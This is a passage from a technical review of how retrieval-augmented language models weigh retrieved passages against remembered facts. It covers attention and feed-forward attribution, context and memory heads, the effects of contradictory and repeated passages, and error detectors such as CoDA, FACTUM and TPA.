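Earlier research had traced much of a model's recall of facts to its feed-forward layers, so the last term roughly measures memory. Suppose these layers add 2.0 to the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney", and one attention step collects the passages. That step would add 1.2 to this lead with all its weight on A, subtract 1.2 with all its weight on B, and leave it unchanged with all its weight on C. If $x_0$ favours neither city, the lead of "Canberra" is $2.0 + 1.2\,(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$.

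| Weights on A, B and C | Added by attention | Added by feed-forward layers | Lead of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | −0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −1.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The model answers "Canberra" whatever the weights on A and B are, so P3 is false here. If memory added only 1.0, the lead in the last row would be −0.20 and the model would answer "Sydney", but a chart of the weights would look the same.

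In a real model, the split is less exact. Feed-forward layers process whatever attention has brought in, so a passage can change the last term as well as the middle one. Attention can also carry remembered facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 adds information about a subject at the subject's own position. At the word "iPhone", for example, it makes the vector point more towards "Apple". Later attention layers move this information to the last token, where it becomes part of the formula's attention term even though no passage supplied it.

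### Heads that favour the passage or the memory

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues studied conflicts between passages and a model's memory by swapping the entities in passages, so that a passage named the wrong person or place. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), Longpre and colleagues found that models rely on memory when passages contradict it. Later experiments show that this depends on the model and the prompt.

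Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 prompts for which the model gave the true answer without the false statement. With the false statement included, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) preferred the false answer 96 per cent of the time. The word "Redefine" may have encouraged this.

In the logit decomposition, the attention parts contributed more to the false answer's lead than the feed-forward parts did. Attention also made most of the contributions against the false answer. Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for almost 70 per cent of all contributions against it. Both attended mainly to the false word, "Google", and lowered its logit.

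Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the weight on the false word by five in these two heads and left all other weights unchanged. The true answer came first in 50 per cent of cases, up from 4 per cent. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, changing three weights raised the figure from 30 to 50 per cent. They tried four multipliers and kept the one that worked best.

The experiment supports P3 for these heads, since changing two weights changed almost half the answers. But more attention to "Google" made the answer "Google" less likely, which is the opposite of what a reader of the weights would expect. If we added up the weights on the false statement over all heads, we would count these two heads as evidence that the model used the statement.

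This division of labour may not fully extend to newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Adjusting two or three weights may therefore have little effect in such a model.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested a similar conflict with questions about capitals. They told a model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. To trace the information, they zeroed the last token's attention to particular words in several neighbouring layers at a time.

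When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" made it less likely. The model evidently recalled the capital by attending to the country's name in the passage. A passage's total attention weight includes the weight on such names, so it can be high because the passage helped the model remember an answer that the passage contradicts.

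Jin and colleagues found "memory heads" in the later layers that bring remembered answers to the last token, and "context heads" that bring answers from the prompt. They scored each head by activation patching and used the scores to choose which heads to switch off. On the questions about capitals, averaged over eight models, switching off context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the passage from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

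The same heads mattered for other kinds of fact, though less consistently. Switching off heads chosen only on capitals raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that came from memory from 18.8 to 73.7 per cent for official languages, and from 52.9 to 76.9 per cent in another test that asked for countries. Jin and colleagues caution that the heads may have other functions, so switching them off could harm abilities the study did not test.

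Memory heads are part of the attention term in the logit split, so a small feed-forward term doesn't mean that the model answered from the passages.

Memory can also influence which passage a model copies from. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a capital, its answer matched its memory 97.6 per cent of the time. Blocking attention to different words suggested that the model was now copying the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. An attention chart could correctly show which statement the model copied from, but not why it copied from that one. Position may also have contributed, because their template put the true statement first.

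### When passages contradict one another

Retrieved passages often disagree about questions that have no settled answer. Naphade collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions of this kind, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and searched the web for passages on both sides, with about nine passages per question. Naphade then compared four models' answers with and without the passages.

Adding the passages changed only 10.4 to 21.5 per cent of the answers that the models gave without them, depending on the model. Many of the unchanged answers may already have agreed with the passages, so these low rates do not mean that the models ignored them.

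To find out what does change an answer, Naphade took 200 questions and gave the model up to ten passages that all opposed its original answer. The passages were different in one condition and paraphrases of a single passage in the other. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Model | Different passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
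| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In all four models, paraphrased repetition changed answers more often than independent evidence did, although it usually took more passages. When an answer changed, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different passages, or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

Softmax is one possible reason why repetition works. If the retriever returns the passage that names Sydney three times, and each copy keeps its score of 1, the three copies together receive 0.49 of the weight and passage A receives 0.45. The false claim now gets more weight than the true one, even though no passage matches the question better than before. But softmax would not explain why paraphrases beat different passages, since different passages with the same scores would get the same weights. Naphade measured only the answers, not attention.

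Other factors had smaller or less certain effects. When the prompt contained one passage supporting the model's original answer and one opposing it, Llama 3.1 70B kept that answer 3.5 per cent more often if the supporting passage came first. Starting with one passage of each kind also made further passages less likely to change the models' answers, and it weakened the effect of repetition.

Larger models tended to change their answers less. On a curve Naphade fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models, the average change in the probability of "yes" falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion. Size accounted for less than half of the variation between the models, so it is a poor guide to how strongly any one model will rely on its memory.

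Asking the model which passage it relied on may not avoid these problems. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to see which one did. The model was right on 26 per cent of 200 questions. Guessing among the nine passages would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so the model's reports contained some information but were usually wrong.

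The test may make the model look somewhat worse than it is. If no passage has much effect, which one ranks as most influential depends partly on chance. Duplicate passages can also hide each other's influence, making a third appear most influential. Even so, the model's own account is a poor substitute for removing the passages.

### Following a passage through the feed-forward layers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the feed-forward layers along with attention. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, begin by removing one sentence at a time. For each token of the original answer, they compare the model's probabilities with and without the sentence, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and add up the results:

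$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\Big(p(r_j \mid C, q)\ \big\|\ p(r_j \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, q)\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the sentence, $C$ the full set of sentences, $q$ the question and $r_j$ a token of the answer. In tests on three question-answering datasets, the highest-scoring sentences matched the labelled evidence more often than those selected using earlier methods, by about 10.7 per cent on average.

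Unlike attention weights, these scores can all be close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, a system should report that it used no evidence from the passages. This is an advantage, but when two sentences state the same fact, both could score near zero, and the system would wrongly report that the answer came from memory.

They then applied the same comparison inside the model. They converted the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer into next-token probabilities, with and without the most important sentence. Removing the sentence mostly affected heads in the upper layers, but it also changed the output of feed-forward layers in the middle and upper parts of the model. This is direct evidence against a strict form of P1, because the sentence enters through attention but its effect continues in feed-forward layers, where attention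 weights don't measure it.

One example from Li and colleagues asks how many wings a mosquito has. The key sentence in the passage contains "a pair of wings", and Qwen2 1.5B answered that a mosquito has two. Near the end of the network, the probability of "two" rose sharply after feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as the feed-forward layers contributing remembered knowledge. The layers may instead have converted "a pair" into "two", in which case the fact came from the passage. The logit split would attribute the rise to the feed-forward layers either way.

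Li and colleagues also weakened the five most important heads and feed-forward layers whenever these pushed the model away from the answer. For Qwen2 7B, the share of answers that contradicted the evidence fell from 13.4 to 8.2 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent when they weakened random components. They adjusted heads and feed-forward layers together, so the result doesn't show how much adjusting the feed-forward layers helped.

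### Too much memory or too much text

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, looked for the layers where answers go wrong even though the passages contain the right evidence. They gave each answer token two scores per layer. The context score $E$ is how closely the token's final vector resembles the passage tokens that the layer attended to most. The memory score $P$ is how much the feed-forward part changes the model's prediction. They then calculated memory's share of the total up to layer $\ell$:

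$$R_\ell = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} P_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (P_k + E_k)}$$

If the first layer has a memory score of 0.3 and a context score of 0.6, the share is 0.33. If the second layer's scores are 0.6 and 0.2, the share rises to 0.53.

This share was almost the same for correct and hallucinated tokens in the early layers but differed in the middle and later ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention brings in too little of the evidence in those layers, which lets the model's memory dominate. An attention chart for one layer could not show this, because it doesn't include how strongly the feed-forward parts responded.

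To correct the problem, CoDA changes only the attention weights in those layers. It raises the weight of tokens whose value vectors resemble those of the most attended passage tokens, and lowers the weight of the others. On HotpotQA, the passages supported 73.1 per cent of the facts in the answers, up from 60.3 per cent. ParamMute, which suppresses feed-forward layers instead, reached 71.1 per cent.

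The gains were not uniform, since at least one other method did slightly better on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA. The measure also counts support rather than influence. The main results compare complete methods, so they don't show how much the memory score helped in choosing the layers.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced the routes in more detail in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* and reached nearly the opposite diagnosis. They used circuit tracing, which follows an effect from one internal unit to the next. They replaced each feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B with a transcoder, which is trained to do the same work with few active units. They kept the attention weights at their original values and calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones and to the answer's logit. They then added up the contributions between tokens to produce a graph for each answer.

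They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their effects were spread over more tokens, while a few tokens dominated the graphs of incorrect answers. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 18th. Attention weights from the answer's tokens would miss much of this, because they record only the last step of each path.

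Guo and colleagues then gave the model 667 questions with a mixture of helpful and distracting passages. In the early layers, correct answers were associated with stronger connections among the question's words, while incorrect answers were associated with stronger connections from the question to answer words in the passages. The model seemed to pick up text that resembled the question before it had processed what the question required.

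The two diagnoses can both be right, because the studies selected different kinds of failure. Shi and colleagues examined answers that contradicted good evidence, while Guo and colleagues included distractors that a model should have ignored. A high total weight on the passages would be a good sign in the first case but could be a bad sign in the second.

Guo and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing the model's attention. In the early layers, they multiplied the weights among the question's words by 1.5 and halved the weights on the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's effect on the words the model was writing. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, but they measured it on the same 667 questions they had used to work out the changes.

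They also trained a detector to recognise wrong answers from the graphs. On average, it was 11.5 per cent more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This comparison does not show what the feed-forward route added, since neither method used attention weights alone. Because the graphs hold the attention weights fixed, they show where information went but not why the model attended to one passage and not another.

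### Detecting errors from both routes

FACTUM, a system by Dassen and colleagues, predicts whether a citation supports the statement before it. It takes four measurements as the model writes the number of the cited document: the similarity between the model's final vector and the passages it attended to, the attention weight on the first token, the length of the vector each feed-forward layer adds, and the angle between that vector and the one attention adds.

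The researchers expected memory to help as well as harm, and the results supported this. In both models they tested, correct citations came with larger feed-forward additions and more attention weight on the first token, the usual attention sink. A chart of attention to the passages would show neither signal. The table gives the AUC for separating correct from unsupported citations using different sets of scores. All rows but the first use the same kind of classifier. ReDeEP is an earlier system that also scores attention and feed-forward layers.

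| Scores | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| How unlikely the model found its own token | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP's context and memory scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| FACTUM's similarity and feed-forward length | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| All four FACTUM scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |

The full set did best, but even 0.737 leaves many errors undetected. Every classifier in the comparison used a feed-forward score, so the gain over attention alone is unknown. The length of a feed-forward addition measures how much a layer changed the vector, but not which fact it added or whether that fact agreed with the passage.

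The meaning of the fourth score depended on the model. When the citation was correct, attention and feed-forward additions pointed in more similar directions in the smaller model but, with the best classifier, in less similar directions in the larger one. The larger model's data included only 107 unsupported citations, so it is hard to say whether this difference is a real effect of size.

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each answer token among seven sources. Four are parts of the text: the question, the retrieved passages, the earlier words of the answer and the current token. The other three are the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation and the starting vector. The method measures the token's probability before and after each part of the model and attributes the difference to that part.

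Suppose a model with one layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 at the start, 0.31 after attention, 0.85 after the feed-forward part and 0.80 after the final normalisation. Crediting each step with the change in probability gives shares of 0.01, 0.30, 0.54 and −0.05. The shares always add up to the final probability, here 0.80, but a step's share depends on what came before it. The feed-forward part might have added much less than 0.54 if attention had not first brought in passage A.

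Dividing attention's 0.30 among the sources brings back problems from earlier sections. TPA first divides it among the heads, using a softmax over their effects on the token's logit, and then divides each head's share in proportion to attention weight. Since a softmax is always positive, a head that lowers the logit is still credited with part of an increase, which would misdescribe the two heads that Ortu and colleagues found. Within a head, the method ignores the value vectors. If a single head gives A, B, C and the question weights of 0.60, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.10, the passages receive 0.27 in total. B receives 0.07 of that, although it names Sydney.

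Lu and colleagues average these figures separately for nouns, verbs, numerals and other types of word, because a large feed-forward share is normal for a word like "the" but more suspicious for a name. They then use the averages to train a classifier to recognise answers that contradict the passages, and do not use the figures as explanations on their own.

NoVo, one of the rival methods, relies on the norms of attention heads, so it is the closest comparison to a detector that uses attention alone. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with labelled errors, TPA had an AUC of 0.787 for Llama 2 7B and 0.868 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.761 and 0.851 for NoVo. For Llama 3 8B, NoVo scored slightly higher, with 0.826 to TPA's 0.821. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so these small gaps are only a rough guide to how much the extra sources help.

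Removing sources from TPA is a more direct test. Performance fell consistently when the researchers left out the retrieved passages or the feed-forward layers, by 3.0 per cent in one case with Llama 2 7B. Leaving out the final normalisation lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 5.8 per cent, so comparing only passages and memory misses some of what helps to predict an error. The signals also varied between closely related models. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals pointed to a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but to a correct answer in Llama 2 13B, so a rule learned on one model could mislead a developer who applied it to the other.
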